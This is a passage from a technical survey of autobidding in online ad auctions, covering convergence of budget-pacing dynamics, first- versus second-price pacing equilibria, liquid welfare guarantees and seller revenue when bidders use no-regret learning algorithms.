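The net changes add up to $1, which is 1% of spending. This is true in every market, because if all bids rise by 1%, the winners stay the same and every price rises by 1%. Afiouni and Kroer call this the scaling identity:

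J_ii + Σ J_ik = S_i

It turns the definition into a simpler test. Let C be the sum of the positive responses to rivals and N the total size of the negative ones. The scaling identity gives J_ii = S_i − C + N, and own-spend dominance requires J_ii to be greater than C + N. N cancels, leaving

C < S_i / 2

The price effects that displacement does not offset must therefore be less than half of the bidder's spending. In the table, C is $15 per unit of log multiplier and the limit is $50. If rival A displaced only 5 cents instead of 45, C would be $55 and the test would fail. Rival B's displacement exceeds its price effect, but the excess would not help, because one rival's displacement cannot offset another's price effect.

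### What follows for three ways of adjusting bids

Afiouni and Kroer prove convergence for three kinds of adjustment. In the simplest, called best response, each bidder jumps to the highest multiplier its budget allows given its rivals' current bids. If rival k changes its log multiplier slightly, a bidder i that is spending its whole budget must change its own by −J_ik / J_ii times as much. Own-spend dominance makes the absolute values of these ratios sum to less than 1. So if no rival changes its multiplier by more than 1%, bidder i changes its own by less than 1%.

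If the condition holds for every bidder wherever its budget is exhausted, there is some γ > 0 such that each round multiplies the largest distance from equilibrium by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.2, at most about 11% of the initial distance remains after ten rounds. There is then only one pacing equilibrium, and bids converge to it from any starting point, even if the bidders take turns irregularly.

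In dual descent, each bidder instead changes its log multiplier by η × (B − S), where B is its budget and S is its expected spending. This is the multiplicative update, with the multiplier kept between a lower limit and 1. The lower limit is the smaller of 1 and the budget divided by the total value of all impressions, because with any lower multiplier the bidder could not spend its budget even if it won every impression.

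Dual descent also converges to the unique equilibrium, but own-spend dominance must hold at every combination of multipliers in this range, since bidders may be over or under budget before they reach it. The step size must not exceed 1 divided by the largest own response, J_ii, in the range. If the largest own response were $95, a bidder that overspent by $10 could cut its bids by at most about 10% in one step. This limit prevents the overshooting that made the multiplicative update chaotic in the two-bidder market.

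Stochastic pacing uses the actual payment in each auction, as real autobidders usually have to. It converges with probability 1 if the condition for dual descent to converge holds, impressions arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The steps must shrink slowly enough for bids to reach the equilibrium from far away, but fast enough for the noise in individual payments to average out. With a constant step size, that noise would keep the bids fluctuating around the equilibrium.

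### How many comparable rivals are enough

To connect the test to observable competition, Afiouni and Kroer use a logit model. Impressions fall into types, such as searches for one product, and each bidder's value varies randomly between impressions of the same type. A parameter σ between 0 and 1 sets the size of this variation. Bidder i then wins a fixed share w of each type for any given set of multipliers, and for every rival the ratio of price effect to displacement effect is

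ρ = σ/(1 − σ) × ((1 − w)^−(1−σ) − 1) / w

The ratio depends only on bidder i's own win share, because a rival that sets twice as much of bidder i's prices also displaces bidder i twice as often. The ratio rises with the win share, because a bidder that wins nearly every impression has few narrow wins to lose.

For σ = 1/2, displacement fully offsets the price effect up to a win share of 61.8%, and offsets more than half of it up to 86.6%. The bidder passes the test if its win share is below 86.6% on every type it spends money on, or if more than half of its spending is on types where its share is at most 61.8%. An advertiser that bids on searches for its own brand name may well win more than 86.6% of them, but it can still pass if most of its spending goes elsewhere.

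Convergence also follows if every bidder has enough comparable rivals on each type; having many bidders in the market as a whole is not sufficient. Again with σ = 1/2, one rival is enough if its average bid is always at least half of the bidder's. If rivals bid only a tenth as much, the formula requires 16 of them. With σ = 1/4, values vary less and weak rivals rarely outbid stronger ones, so the formula requires about 900 such rivals.

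These comparisons are strict because they compare the rival's bid at its lowest possible multiplier with the bidder's bid at a multiplier of 1. If a rival's budget is 5% of the total value on offer to it, its lowest possible multiplier is 0.05. A real market may stay far from such extreme combinations, in which case the test requires more competition than necessary.

The fluid model has infinitely many impressions, but in a market with a few fixed items, a tiny change in bids usually leaves all the winners unchanged. The displacement effects and the bidder's own response are then both zero, so the test fails. Afiouni and Kroer therefore compare finite markets with a fluid market that passes a slightly stronger version of the test. If spending in the two markets is close enough, best responses bring the finite market's bids near the fluid equilibrium.

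When impressions are drawn at random, the gap in spending shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. With ten bidders and a million impressions, the proven bound guarantees with 95% probability that the gap in average spending per impression is at most about 10% of the largest value an impression can have. The actual gap would usually be much smaller.

### Where the test fails, and where bids settle anyway

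The test fails most clearly when a bidder wins everything by a wide margin at a price set by a weaker rival. Suppose the bidders in the three-bidder ring have budgets instead of return targets. Bidder 1 wins item 1 easily and pays bidder 3's bid. If bidder 3 bids 1% more, bidder 1 still wins the item and pays 1% more, so C equals S_1, which is twice the limit. Bidder 1's own multiplier has no effect on its spending. The same is true of the other two bidders, and the bids in this ring spiral away from equilibrium.

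Failing the test does not prove that bids will keep moving, because own-spend dominance is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The ring shows how large the gap can be. Suppose values vary a little, so that each rival that sets a price also displaces a share d of the spending it prices. Ignoring the few impressions on which the weaker bidder comes out ahead, bidder 1's responses are

- 2dS to its own log multiplier, since it can win narrowly lost impressions of both the item it usually wins and the one it usually loses
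- (1 − d)S to bidder 3's, which sets its prices
- −dS to bidder 2's, which can only take impressions from it

The one-half rule requires 1 − d to be below 1/2, so d must exceed 1/2. But if every bidder uses the multiplicative update in very small steps, the eigenvalues governing the rotating swings are 1/2 − 3d ± 0.866i, in units of spending times step size. Their real part is negative once d exceeds 1/6, so bids that start near the equilibrium spiral inward and settle. For d between about 1/6 and 1/2, this ring is therefore stable near its equilibrium even though it fails the one-half rule.

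Afiouni and Kroer acknowledge that it is not known how often pacing still converges when the test fails. They suggest that platforms could estimate both effects from the two highest bids in each auction to find the parts of a market most at risk of instability. Their results assume fixed spending targets and stable demand, and do not cover return targets.

### First-price payments remove the price effect

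Under first-price payments, the winner pays its own bid, so a rival's higher bid can reduce a bidder's spending by taking impressions away, but it can never increase that spending. C is therefore zero, and every bidder with positive spending passes the test. In the three-bidder ring with budgets, each bidder's spending would depend only on its own multiplier as long as it kept winning its usual item, so each could find the right multiplier independently.

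Afiouni and Kroer prove that in the fluid model, bidders that repeatedly choose the highest multiplier their budgets allow always converge to a unique first-price pacing equilibrium. This equilibrium satisfies the same four conditions as the second-price version, except that the winner pays its own bid. The two-bidder cycle that Borgs and colleagues found depends on near-ties over identical impressions, which the fluid model excludes, so it is consistent with this result.

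*Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the equilibrium multipliers are unique even with a finite number of items. If two sets of multipliers each keep all bidders within budget, so does the set that gives each bidder the higher of its two multipliers. In this combined set, each bidder bids as it did in one of the original sets, and its rivals bid at least as much as they did there. It pays the same prices and wins no more, so it stays within budget. Repeating this leads to a highest affordable set of multipliers, which is the only equilibrium and earns the most revenue of all affordable sets.

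The earlier market with two second-price equilibria, where each bidder has $5.50 to spend and values its preferred item at $100, has only one equilibrium under first-price payments. In that equilibrium, both multipliers are 0.055, and each bidder pays $5.50 for its preferred item.

The equilibrium is also easy to compute, because it solves a convex optimisation problem known as an Eisenberg–Gale program:

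maximise Σ (B_i × ln u_i − w_i)

Here w_i ≥ 0 is bidder i's unspent money, u_i is the value the bidder wins plus w_i, and no item can be sold more than once. Bidder i's multiplier is B_i / u_i, which gives 5.50/100 = 0.055 in the example. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) uses a version of this program for pages with several advertising slots.

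Small changes to budgets cannot cause large changes in the equilibrium. Conitzer and colleagues show that if one bidder's budget grows by 10%, no multiplier falls, and none rises by more than 10%. Bids that track the equilibrium therefore need to change only a little when an advertiser adjusts its budget slightly.

### Return targets and mixed payment rules

With return targets, first-price payments simplify the dynamics even more. A bidder with multiplier m_i pays m_i times its value for everything it wins, so its slack is

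U_i = (1 − m_i) × value won

The slack is positive when a bidder's multiplier is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. Rivals' bids affect how much the bidder wins, and so how fast its multiplier moves, but not the direction. Paes Leme and colleagues use this to prove that all multipliers converge to 1 in the smooth limit of very small steps, whatever the structure of the market. With the additive update in discrete steps of size η, if a bidder always wins a total value of V, each step scales its multiplier's distance from 1 by 1 − ηV, so the multiplier overshoots by more and more if ηV is above 2.

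Paes Leme and colleagues also simulated auctions in which the winner pays λ × (second-highest bid) + (1 − λ) × (own bid). The bidders were value maximisers with return targets, in a market made of two coupled three-bidder rings. At λ = 1, a pure second-price auction, the multipliers never settle. As λ falls, they swing over a narrower range, and below about 0.85 they converge.

A threshold of about this size also follows from the equations for a single three-bidder ring with fixed values. Bidder 1 wins an item worth 2 to it, so its slack becomes

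U_1 = 2 − λm_3 − 2(1 − λ)m_1

The balanced multiplier is 2/(2 − λ), which falls from 2 to 1 as the auction changes from second-price to first-price. The eigenvalues of the rotating swings are λ/2 − 2(1 − λ) ± 0.866λi, so the swings die out when λ is below 0.8. A first-price share of just over 20% is enough to stop them here, because a bidder that raises its multiplier immediately pays more for an item it was already winning. The simulated market differs in its size and in its random values, so its threshold need not match this one exactly, and other markets may have quite different thresholds.

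### Beyond single-item auctions

Many platforms sell several slots at once or apply their own allocation rules. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, find that under mild convexity assumptions the equilibrium is still unique and can still be computed with a convex program, as in first-price auctions. This holds whenever the platform chooses the feasible allocation with the highest total of paced bids and charges each winner its own bid.

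For more general rules, they assume that if a bidder keeps its bid fixed and its rivals lower theirs, its payment cannot fall. First-price auctions meet this assumption, as do some rules for sharing limited capacity, but second-price auctions do not. With small random perturbations of the bids, an update like that of Borgs and colleagues then converges to an approximate equilibrium if payments respond strongly enough when all bids change by the same percentage. Under a weaker version of this condition, Afiouni and Kroer prove only that the average multipliers form an approximate equilibrium when bidders use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, so the bids themselves might keep moving.

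### Why scaling all bids equally can be a poor strategy

The first-price results assume that each bidder scales all its values by one factor. But a bidder in a first-price auction would do better by bidding just above its strongest rival on each impression.

The four-item example from the beginning shows how much value a value maximiser with a return target can lose by using one multiplier for every item. The items are worth 3, 5, 7 and 6, and the highest rival bids are 2, 5, 8 and 12. Under first-price payments, a multiplier of 1 wins the first two items for 8, which exactly meets the target. To win the third as well, the bidder would need a multiplier of 8/7 and would pay about 17.1 for a value of 15. With separate bids of 2, 5 and 8, it could win all three for 15. The bids therefore converge to a multiplier that gives the bidder little more than half the value it could have won with separate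 bids.

Profit maximisers have a similar problem. In a first-price pacing equilibrium, a bidder that does not spend its whole budget has a multiplier of 1, so it bids its full value and makes no profit. In simulations by Conitzer and colleagues, the possible gain from misreporting values shrinks quickly as more bidders compete, but they do not claim it disappears in markets with little competition.

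Bidders can also do better. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) gives an algorithm that a single bidder with a budget can use to learn how to bid for each value. Its regret over T auctions grows roughly as √T if the bidder receives full feedback on rival bids, and as T^(7/12) if it sees only some of them. In both cases, the average regret per auction approaches zero as T grows.

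The convergence proofs for first-price pacing do not cover a market where every bidder learns in this way. If bidders each try to stay just above the others, their bids may cycle even without a second-price effect. Conitzer and colleagues note that the first search advertising platforms used pay-your-bid auctions, which led directly to cyclic bidding.

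## Efficiency guarantees that hold without convergence

Even if bids never settle, the total value that bidders receive over a long run of auctions can have a lower bound. The known bounds depend on how each autobidder tracks its spending or how well it does in hindsight, so they hold whether bids converge, cycle or behave chaotically.

### Half of the optimum on any path

Gaitonde and colleagues study bidders with budgets that all use the additive rule described at the beginning. Each bids v / (1 + μ) and raises μ when it spends more than planned. Over T rounds,

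expected liquid welfare ≥ ½ × optimum − error

The optimum is the highest expected liquid welfare achievable by allocating the impressions directly, even with advance knowledge of every value. With n bidders, T rounds and a highest possible value of v̄, the error term in the proof is about ½ × n × v̄ × √(T ln(v̄nT)). For ten bidders, a million rounds and a highest value of $1, the error term is about $20,000, while liquid welfare can be at most $1 million. For 10,000 rounds, the error term is about $1,700 and liquid welfare can be at most $10,000, so the guarantee is weak for short campaigns.

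Within a round, the bidders' values may be correlated in any way, for example because several advertisers want the same users. Across rounds, values must be independent and come from the same distribution. This requirement excludes demand that rises every evening or before a holiday.

The theorem covers every core auction. In a core auction, no bidder pays more than its bid and, judging by the bids, no group of bidders could make a side deal with the seller that leaves both the group and the seller better off. With a single item, this means the winner pays at least the highest losing bid. First-price and second-price auctions are core auctions, as is the generalised second-price auction, which ranks ads by bid and charges each advertiser the next bid below its own.

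### Why spending can stand in for equilibrium

Let ρ be a bidder's planned spend per auction, its budget divided by T. Liquid welfare caps each bidder's contribution at its budget, so a bidder that wins at least that much value already contributes as much as it could in the optimum. The remaining bidders win less value than their budgets, and each of their auctions falls into one of two cases, depending on whether μ is zero.

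While μ is above zero, the bidder spends at about the planned rate. In the earlier example with ρ = 10 cents, a bidder at μ = 0 wins an impression for 30 cents, which raises μ to 0.1. It then loses two auctions, which lowers μ to 0.05 and then to zero. Over the three auctions it has spent 30 cents, as planned. The same holds, give or take one auction, for any stretch between two times when μ is zero, because μ rises and falls in proportion to the gap between actual and planned spend. The bidder never pays more than an impression is worth to it, so it also wins at least ρ in value per auction, which is the most it could count for in the optimum.

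When μ is zero, the bidder bids its full value. If the optimal allocation would give it an impression, it either wins that impression or loses to someone who pays at least what the impression was worth to it. Revenue is therefore at least as large as any value the bidder misses.

Adding this up over all bidders and rounds gives

liquid welfare + revenue ≥ optimum − error

Revenue can never exceed liquid welfare, so liquid welfare is at least half of the right-hand side.

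This sum could still be wrong if a bidder happened to be at μ = 0 mostly in rounds when the optimum would have given it unusually valuable impressions. But the autobidder sets μ before it learns the round's value, so this can happen only by chance, and the error term covers it.

The proof works for any step size and, while μ is positive, any bid that does not exceed the value. The bid can therefore be v × exp(−μ), which turns the rule into the multiplicative update with a pacing multiplier of at most 1. For bidders with budgets, both updates thus guarantee at least half of the optimum, even when the steps are large enough to cause chaos.

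### Adding return targets

A similar bound holds for value maximisers that have only a return target and use the additive update in very small steps. Values are again divided by τ. In a second-price auction without reserve prices, a bidder whose multiplier starts at 1 or more never lets it fall below 1, so it always bids at least its value. For every item, the bidder that should win under the optimal allocation either wins it or loses to a bidder who pays at least that bidder's value. Value plus revenue is therefore at least the optimum at every moment. Over a long run, each bidder meets its target on average, so revenue can exceed value by only a negligible amount. Average value is then at least half the optimum, including in the three-bidder ring, where bids never settle.

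Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*, give bidders with both a budget and a return target a separate μ for each constraint. In every round the autobidder bids according to whichever μ gives the lower bid. It then updates both from the actual outcome, including the one that did not set the bid, so that each μ stays in line with the total slack or unspent money so far. The autobidder also starts with bids low enough to be safe, and raises them only after it has built up some slack. It therefore never breaks either constraint, whatever its rivals do.

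If all bidders use this algorithm with small enough steps, expected liquid welfare is again at least half the optimum, minus an error that grows roughly as √T. The proof separates rounds by whether a bidder bids at least its value (in units of the return target). If it does, someone pays for any impression it misses. If it bids less, the budget must be the reason, and the bidder's spending keeps pace with the plan.

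### Two bidders that lose almost half

A market with two items shows that the guarantee cannot be much better than one half. Two value maximisers with return targets bid in second-price auctions. Bidder 1 values the items at v and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and v. If each wins its preferred item, liquid welfare is 2v.

Now let bidder 1 have a multiplier of v + 1 and bidder 2 a multiplier of 1. With v = 10, bidder 1 bids 110 and 11, and bidder 2 bids 1 and 10. Bidder 1 wins the first item for 1 and the second for 10. It pays 11 for a total value of 11, which meets its target exactly. Bidder 2 wins nothing. To win the second item, it would have to pay bidder 1's bid of 11 for something worth 10 to it.

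| v | One bidder wins both: v + 1 | Each wins its preferred item: 2v | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| 100 | 101 | 200 | 50.5% |

Lucier and colleagues caution that a bad equilibrium limits a learning rule only if the rule can reach it. The rule can reach one in this market because, as in the earlier case of v = 2, the additive update with very small steps widens any small lead until one bidder can just afford both items.

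Another of their examples shows that budgets can cause the same loss under first-price payments. One bidder values a divisible item at $10 but has only $1 to spend, and a rival with unlimited money values it at $1. Both bid $1 and the first bidder takes the whole item, so liquid welfare is $1. Giving the first bidder a tenth of the item and the rival the rest would raise it to $1.90.

### Why low regret is not enough

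By contrast, low regret does not guarantee any fixed share of liquid welfare when bidders have budgets. Gaitonde and colleagues show this with two bidders in second-price auctions. Bidder 1 values every impression at $2 but has a tiny budget, say 1 cent per auction. Bidder 2 values every impression at $1 and has a budget of $1 per auction.

Suppose bidder 1 always bids $2 and bidder 2 always bids zero. Bidder 1 wins everything for free, so it could not do better. Bidder 2 could win only by bidding more than $2, and would then pay $2 for something worth $1 to it. Both therefore have zero regret. Yet liquid welfare is only 1 cent per auction, because bidder 1's budget caps its contribution. Giving every impression to bidder 2 would yield $1 per auction. Shrinking bidder 1's budget further can bring the ratio of the first figure to the second arbitrarily close to zero.

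Gradient pacing does not get stuck here. Bidder 2 has spent nothing, so its μ is zero and it bids its full $1. Bidder 1 then pays $1 each time it wins, a hundred times its planned spend per auction, and its μ rises until it wins only about one auction in a hundred. Bidder 2 wins the rest, and liquid welfare is close to the optimum.

Gradient pacing succeeds because a bidder with money left over returns to bidding its full value. Low regret does not require this, since a bidder pays nothing for a losing bid, whether it is zero or $1. The difference matters a great deal to the other bidders, because a losing bid sets the price the winner pays.

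In the December 2025 version of their paper, Gaitonde and colleagues turn this into a general condition. For some small c, in each auction either the bidder must bid at least 1 − c of its value, or the auction must belong to a group in which the bidder's spending accounts for value of at least 1 − c times the planned spend. The guarantee is then (1 − c)/2 of the optimum, minus the usual error. Three "optimistic" variants of gradient pacing, which also use a forecast of the next error, meet the condition with c = 4v̄√(η/ρ), where v̄ is the highest value, η is the step size and ρ is the planned spend. If v̄ is $1 and ρ is 10 cents, a step size of 0.001 gives c = 0.4 and a guarantee of 30%, while a step size of 0.00001 gives 48%.

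### First-price auctions ask less of the algorithm

Under first-price payments, low regret is enough to guarantee a fraction of the optimal liquid welfare. In *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, Fikioris and Tardos (2022) consider profit maximisers who have budgets, may use any algorithm, and have values that may follow any pattern over time. If each bidder earns about as much profit as it would have with the best fixed multiplier in hindsight, liquid welfare is at least 1/(1 + √2), or about 41%, of the optimum. They also construct a market where such bidders reach only half of the optimum.

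The proof uses what a bidder would have earned with a multiplier of about 0.71. If the bidder would have run out of money, it would have won at least $1.41 of value for every dollar spent, for a profit of about 41% of its budget. If it would not have run out, it could have won every impression priced below 71% of its value. If a bidder in this second case earns little, prices must have been high, and in a first-price auction the winner pays those prices. In the second-price example, by contrast, bidder 1 kept its rival out with a bid of $2 and paid nothing.

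The assumption about profit is the weak point, because no algorithm can guarantee that it holds if values and rival bids may change arbitrarily. Fikioris and Tardos give an algorithm that guarantees a fraction B/T of the best fixed multiplier's profit, where B is the budget, T is the number of auctions and the highest value is $1. With a budget of 10 cents per auction, that fraction is a tenth, and the welfare guarantee drops to just over 9%.

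Later work has sharpened the constants, mostly stating them as a price of anarchy, which *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) defines as the worst-case ratio of optimal liquid welfare to the expected liquid welfare of an equilibrium. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, study coarse correlated equilibria, the patterns that play approaches when every bidder has low regret. For profit maximisers in first-price auctions, the exact ratio is 2.188, which guarantees about 46% of optimal liquid welfare. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues had proved this for bidders that choose each bid freely, and Kroll and colleagues show that it also holds when each bidder must scale all its values by a single multiplier.

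They find ratios of 2 for second-price auctions and 2.582 for generalised second-price auctions, but only if bidders do not overbid. This assumption is needed to rule out the example above, in which a bidder with a cent to spend per auction keeps bidding $2. The ratios may also depend on behaviour that real autobidders cannot achieve, because no fast method gives all budgeted bidders low regret in every second-price market.

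Knowing which algorithm bidders use can therefore give a stronger guarantee than knowing only that their regret is low. In generalised second-price auctions, gradient pacing guarantees 50% of the optimum, while low regret without overbidding guarantees only 39%. Kroll and colleagues cite a proof that first-price equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient when bidders are value maximisers with budgets and a single multiplier each. The 50% guarantee for gradient pacing still applies to such bidders because it does not depend on what they are trying to maximise.

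### What a single bidder can expect

A guarantee for the whole market does not ensure a good outcome for any particular advertiser. In the two-item market with v = 10, bidder 2 ends up with nothing, although an item worth 10 to it was for sale in every round. It still meets its return target, because it pays nothing.

For individual bidders with budgets, Gaitonde and colleagues prove a separate result, measured against the perfect pacing sequence. In round t, the perfect μ is the one at which expected spending equals ρ exactly, or zero if the bidder would spend less than ρ even at its full value. Let P be the total distance that the perfect μ travels over the T rounds. With a step size of 1/√T, under some smoothness conditions,

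regret ≤ C × √(P + 1) × T^(3/4)

for some constant C. Regret per round vanishes if P grows more slowly than √T. This holds even if rivals choose their bids to cause trouble, and for profit and value maximisers alike.

Despite its name, the perfect pacing benchmark can be suboptimal, because it spends evenly even when waiting would be better. Suppose a bidder has $100 to spend on 1,000 impressions worth $1 each. The first 500 cost about 50 cents each and the other 500 about 20 cents. Perfect pacing spends $50 on each half and wins 100 impressions in the first and 250 in the second. A constant multiplier of 0.3 would have skipped the expensive half and won all 500 cheap ones. Gaitonde and colleagues deliberately accept this weakness because no algorithm can know in advance whether saving will help.

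The result also gives no guarantee in the case where it would be most useful, when all bidders run the algorithm with steps of 1/√T. Each bidder's perfect μ can then shift by an amount of order 1/√T in every round, so P can reach the order of √T. The bound on regret then grows as fast as T, which is just too fast to guarantee anything. The guarantee does hold for a bidder whose rivals use much smaller steps, but not for those rivals. The impossibility result of Yang and colleagues does not directly settle whether all bidders could keep up with their perfect pacing sequences at once, because it uses a more demanding benchmark.

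### Revenue, volatility and whether half is enough

An efficient market may earn the platform nothing. If two bidders in second-price auctions want different items and nobody else bids, both win for free. Liquid welfare is then at its maximum, but revenue is zero. Lucier and colleagues list revenue among the open questions.

For value maximisers with only return targets, the earlier argument also gives a revenue guarantee, as long as no multiplier grows without limit. Each bidder's average slack then tends to zero, so average revenue equals average liquid welfare and is also at least half the optimum. With a cap on bids, revenue can fall below liquid welfare because bidders may have slack they cannot use. For auctions where winners pay their own bids and the platform maximises the total of paced bids, Afiouni and Kroer prove that revenue equals liquid welfare and is at least half the optimum,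 but only in a pacing equilibrium, so the bids must have settled.

The welfare bounds apply to totals over the whole run, so they don't limit volatility. In the chaotic two-bidder market, total value was always the highest possible, even though revenue swung widely from round to round. Such a market could be difficult for an advertiser that reports monthly or a platform that forecasts quarterly.

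A guarantee of half the optimum is low for an industry of this size, but convergence would not improve it, because one half is also the best general guarantee for pacing equilibria in second-price auctions. Gaitonde and colleagues think a better factor is unlikely against the same optimum and suggest looking for a fairer benchmark. For learning bidders with return targets, the hardness results in second-price auctions rule out only guarantees better than a factor of about 1.23, and Anagnostides and colleagues leave open what is possible between 1.23 and 2.

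Typical markets may do far better than the worst case, but a worst-case proof cannot show whether they do. Lucier and colleagues simulated 16 bidders over 9,000 rounds in twelve settings, which combined both payment rules, two budget levels and three distributions of values. Their algorithm performed well both when the multipliers settled and when they did not. All the algorithms compared, including two naive ones that badly overshot their constraints, reached similar liquid welfare.

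## Profit-maximising learners without budgets: what theory and simulation say about revenue

The welfare guarantees put few limits on revenue, and budgets and return targets make it hard to see why a seller earns less than expected. Much of the research on revenue therefore focuses on a simpler market, in which a platform repeatedly sells the same kind of item to profit maximisers without spending limits.

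Auction theory predicts that if bidders' values are fixed and known to everyone, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays about the second-highest value under either payment rule. With values of 1 and 0.5, revenue should be 0.5 per auction. Learning bidders sometimes produce this revenue and sometimes much less.

### Keeping score of every bid

Each bidder in these studies has a finite list of possible bids, such as every multiple of 5 cents, and learns which to use. Multiplicative weights, the most common algorithm, gives each bid a weight and chooses bids with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each auction, it multiplies each bid's weight by exp(η × the profit the bid would have earned). The formula resembles the multiplicative update, but it changes the probabilities of bids instead of a pacing multiplier.

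Multiplicative weights is one of a wider class of algorithms called mean-based, which rarely choose bids that would have done badly in the past. A bid's score is the average profit it would have earned if the bidder had used it in every past auction. If one bid's score trails another's by more than a small margin γ, a mean-based algorithm chooses the lower-scoring bid with probability at most γ (up to a scaling of the margin), and γ shrinks to zero over time. This makes such bidders predictable enough for a strategic seller to exploit.

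A mean-based algorithm can have high regret. One example is follow the leader, which always chooses the bid with the highest score.

### Second-price auctions: the runner-up has nothing to gain

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, study two bidders that use multiplicative weights in second-price auctions and never bid above their values. The bidder with the higher value eventually wins every auction, as theory predicts, but pays less than the other bidder's value.

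To see why, suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1, bidder 2 values it at 0.5, and bids are multiples of 0.1. Bidder 2 starts with six equally likely bids, from 0 to 0.5, which average 0.25. It bids 0.5 at least one time in six, and bidder 1 then loses if it has bid less, missing a profit of 0.5. Bids of 0.6 or more never lose, so bidder 1 soon stops making low bids. All six of bidder 2's bids then earn exactly zero, so their weights stop changing and the average price stays where the early auctions left it.

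Bidder 2 does learn something from those early auctions. Suppose bidder 1 bids 0.2 in one of them. Bids of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would each have earned bidder 2 a profit of 0.3, so with η = 0.1 the weights on those bids rise by 3%, and bidder 2's average bid rises from 0.25 to 0.252. Bidder 2 would need a great many such auctions to learn to bid 0.5, but they end when bidder 1 stops bidding low. A smaller step size does not help, because although bidder 1 then takes longer to abandon its low bids, each auction changes bidder 2's weights by proportionally less.

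Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the average price stays strictly below the second-highest value whenever the two bidders' values differ. In their simulation of five million auctions with values of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27, little more than half the forecast of 0.5. Both bidders had almost no regret. Bidder 2, whose value was 0.5, could not have profited by bidding differently, but the seller would have received the forecast price only if bidder 2 had bid 0.5.

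The low price also gives advertisers a reason to misreport their values to their own bidding software. An advertiser with a value of 0.4 that reports it truthfully loses every auction against a rival with a value of 0.5. If it reports a value of 1, its software always wins at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of 0.13 per auction. Reporting the true value to a learning algorithm is therefore not always the best strategy in a second-price auction, even though bidding the true value is optimal for someone who bids directly.

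*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that tiny payments between bidders can lower the price further, to zero. If the bidder with the highest value can promise the others such a payment for bidding zero, their software learns to bid zero, since it would otherwise earn nothing.

All this depends on the same bidder losing every time. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies bidders that each get a new value every round and start with a long phase of random bids. After that phase, mean-based bidders bid their true values with high probability in every later round. During the random phase, each bidder sees many rounds where bidding its value earns more than bidding less. Later, a bidder that loses with a low value in one round may win with a high value in another, so truthful bidding keeps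 its advantage.

The proof requires a long phase of random bidding. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the term in the bound that depends on this phase falls below 5% only after about 5.6 million random rounds. Feng and colleagues found much faster convergence in their experiments. Kolumbus and Nisan expect a smaller loss in practice than in their simulations because real advertisers' values vary between impressions, but they say it is far from clear that the loss is small.

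### Why low regret alone does not protect first-price revenue

Under first-price payments, if the winner bids less than the runner-up's value, the runner-up can profit by outbidding it. One might therefore expect any sensible learning algorithm to push the price up to the second-highest value.

Low regret does not guarantee this. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two bidders that both value the item at 1. In each round they submit the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often. The average price is 0.4575, and each bidder wins half the time, for an average profit of 0.271. A fixed bid just above 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 would earn at most 0.27, and one just above zero would earn 0.25. Neither bidder therefore has any regret, yet the seller receives less than half of the second-highest value. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Feldman, Lucier and Nisan that a coarse correlated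 equilibrium can bring in as little as 26% of that value.

Two low-regret algorithms could produce this pattern if their designers had agreed on it in advance and made each algorithm revert to ordinary learning if the other deviated. Mean-based algorithms would abandon it, because a bid of 0 wins only half of the ties at 0, while a bid of 0.01 wins all those rounds and does no worse in the others. Once both bidders stopped bidding 0, the same argument would apply to 0.46, the lowest bid still in use.

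Kolumbus and Nisan use this reasoning to prove that if the record of play between two mean-based, low-regret bidders converges, the price converges to within a few bid steps of the second-highest value. Advertisers then have no reason to misreport their values to their software, so the first-price auction is the truthful one at this level. Kolumbus and Nisan do not prove that play converges. It did in their simulations, but very slowly when both bidders had the same value.

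### How many bidders share the highest value

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, work out when mean-based bidders converge. Values are whole numbers that never change, and bids are whole numbers below the bidder's value. The answer depends on how many bidders share the highest value:

| Bidders with the highest value | Share of rounds in which bids form an equilibrium | Bidding probabilities in late rounds |
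|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Tends to 100% | Settle |
| Two | Tends to 100% | May not settle |
| One | May stay below 100% | May not settle |

Suppose three bidders each value the item at 10. They first learn that bidding 1 is better than bidding 0, then that 2 is better than 1, and so on up to 9. At the last step, three bidders tied at 8 each earn 2/3 on average, and one that moves to 9 earns 1. With only two bidders, a tie at 8 earns each of them 1 on average, so moving to 9 gains nothing. They may end up bidding either 8 or 9, and some mean-based algorithms bid 8 in nearly every round but never stop bidding 9 occasionally.

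When one bidder has the highest value, the bids can cycle. For example, three follow-the-leader bidders with values of 10, 7 and 7 can repeat the bids (7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6) and (7, 1, 1). Bidder 1 could have won the third round with a bid of 2, but bidding 2 every time would win only one round in three, for an average profit of 2.67 per round, while bidding 7 earns 3 in every round. The bids never settle at an equilibrium, but the seller still receives the second-highest value, 7, in every round.

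### Gradient ascent and swap regret

Two papers from June 2026 prove revenue guarantees without assuming that play converges or that several bidders share the highest value. Both again assume that bidders' values are fixed.

Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, study online gradient ascent. The bidder keeps a probability for each bid, shifts these probabilities in proportion to each bid's expected profit, and then adjusts them so that they again add up to 1. This algorithm has low regret but is not mean-based. If the two bidders with the highest values use it with suitably shrinking step sizes, long-run average revenue is at least the second-highest value minus two bid increments (2 cents if bids are in whole cents). The other bidders may do anything except bid above their values. The guarantee covers average revenue, so the bids may keep moving.

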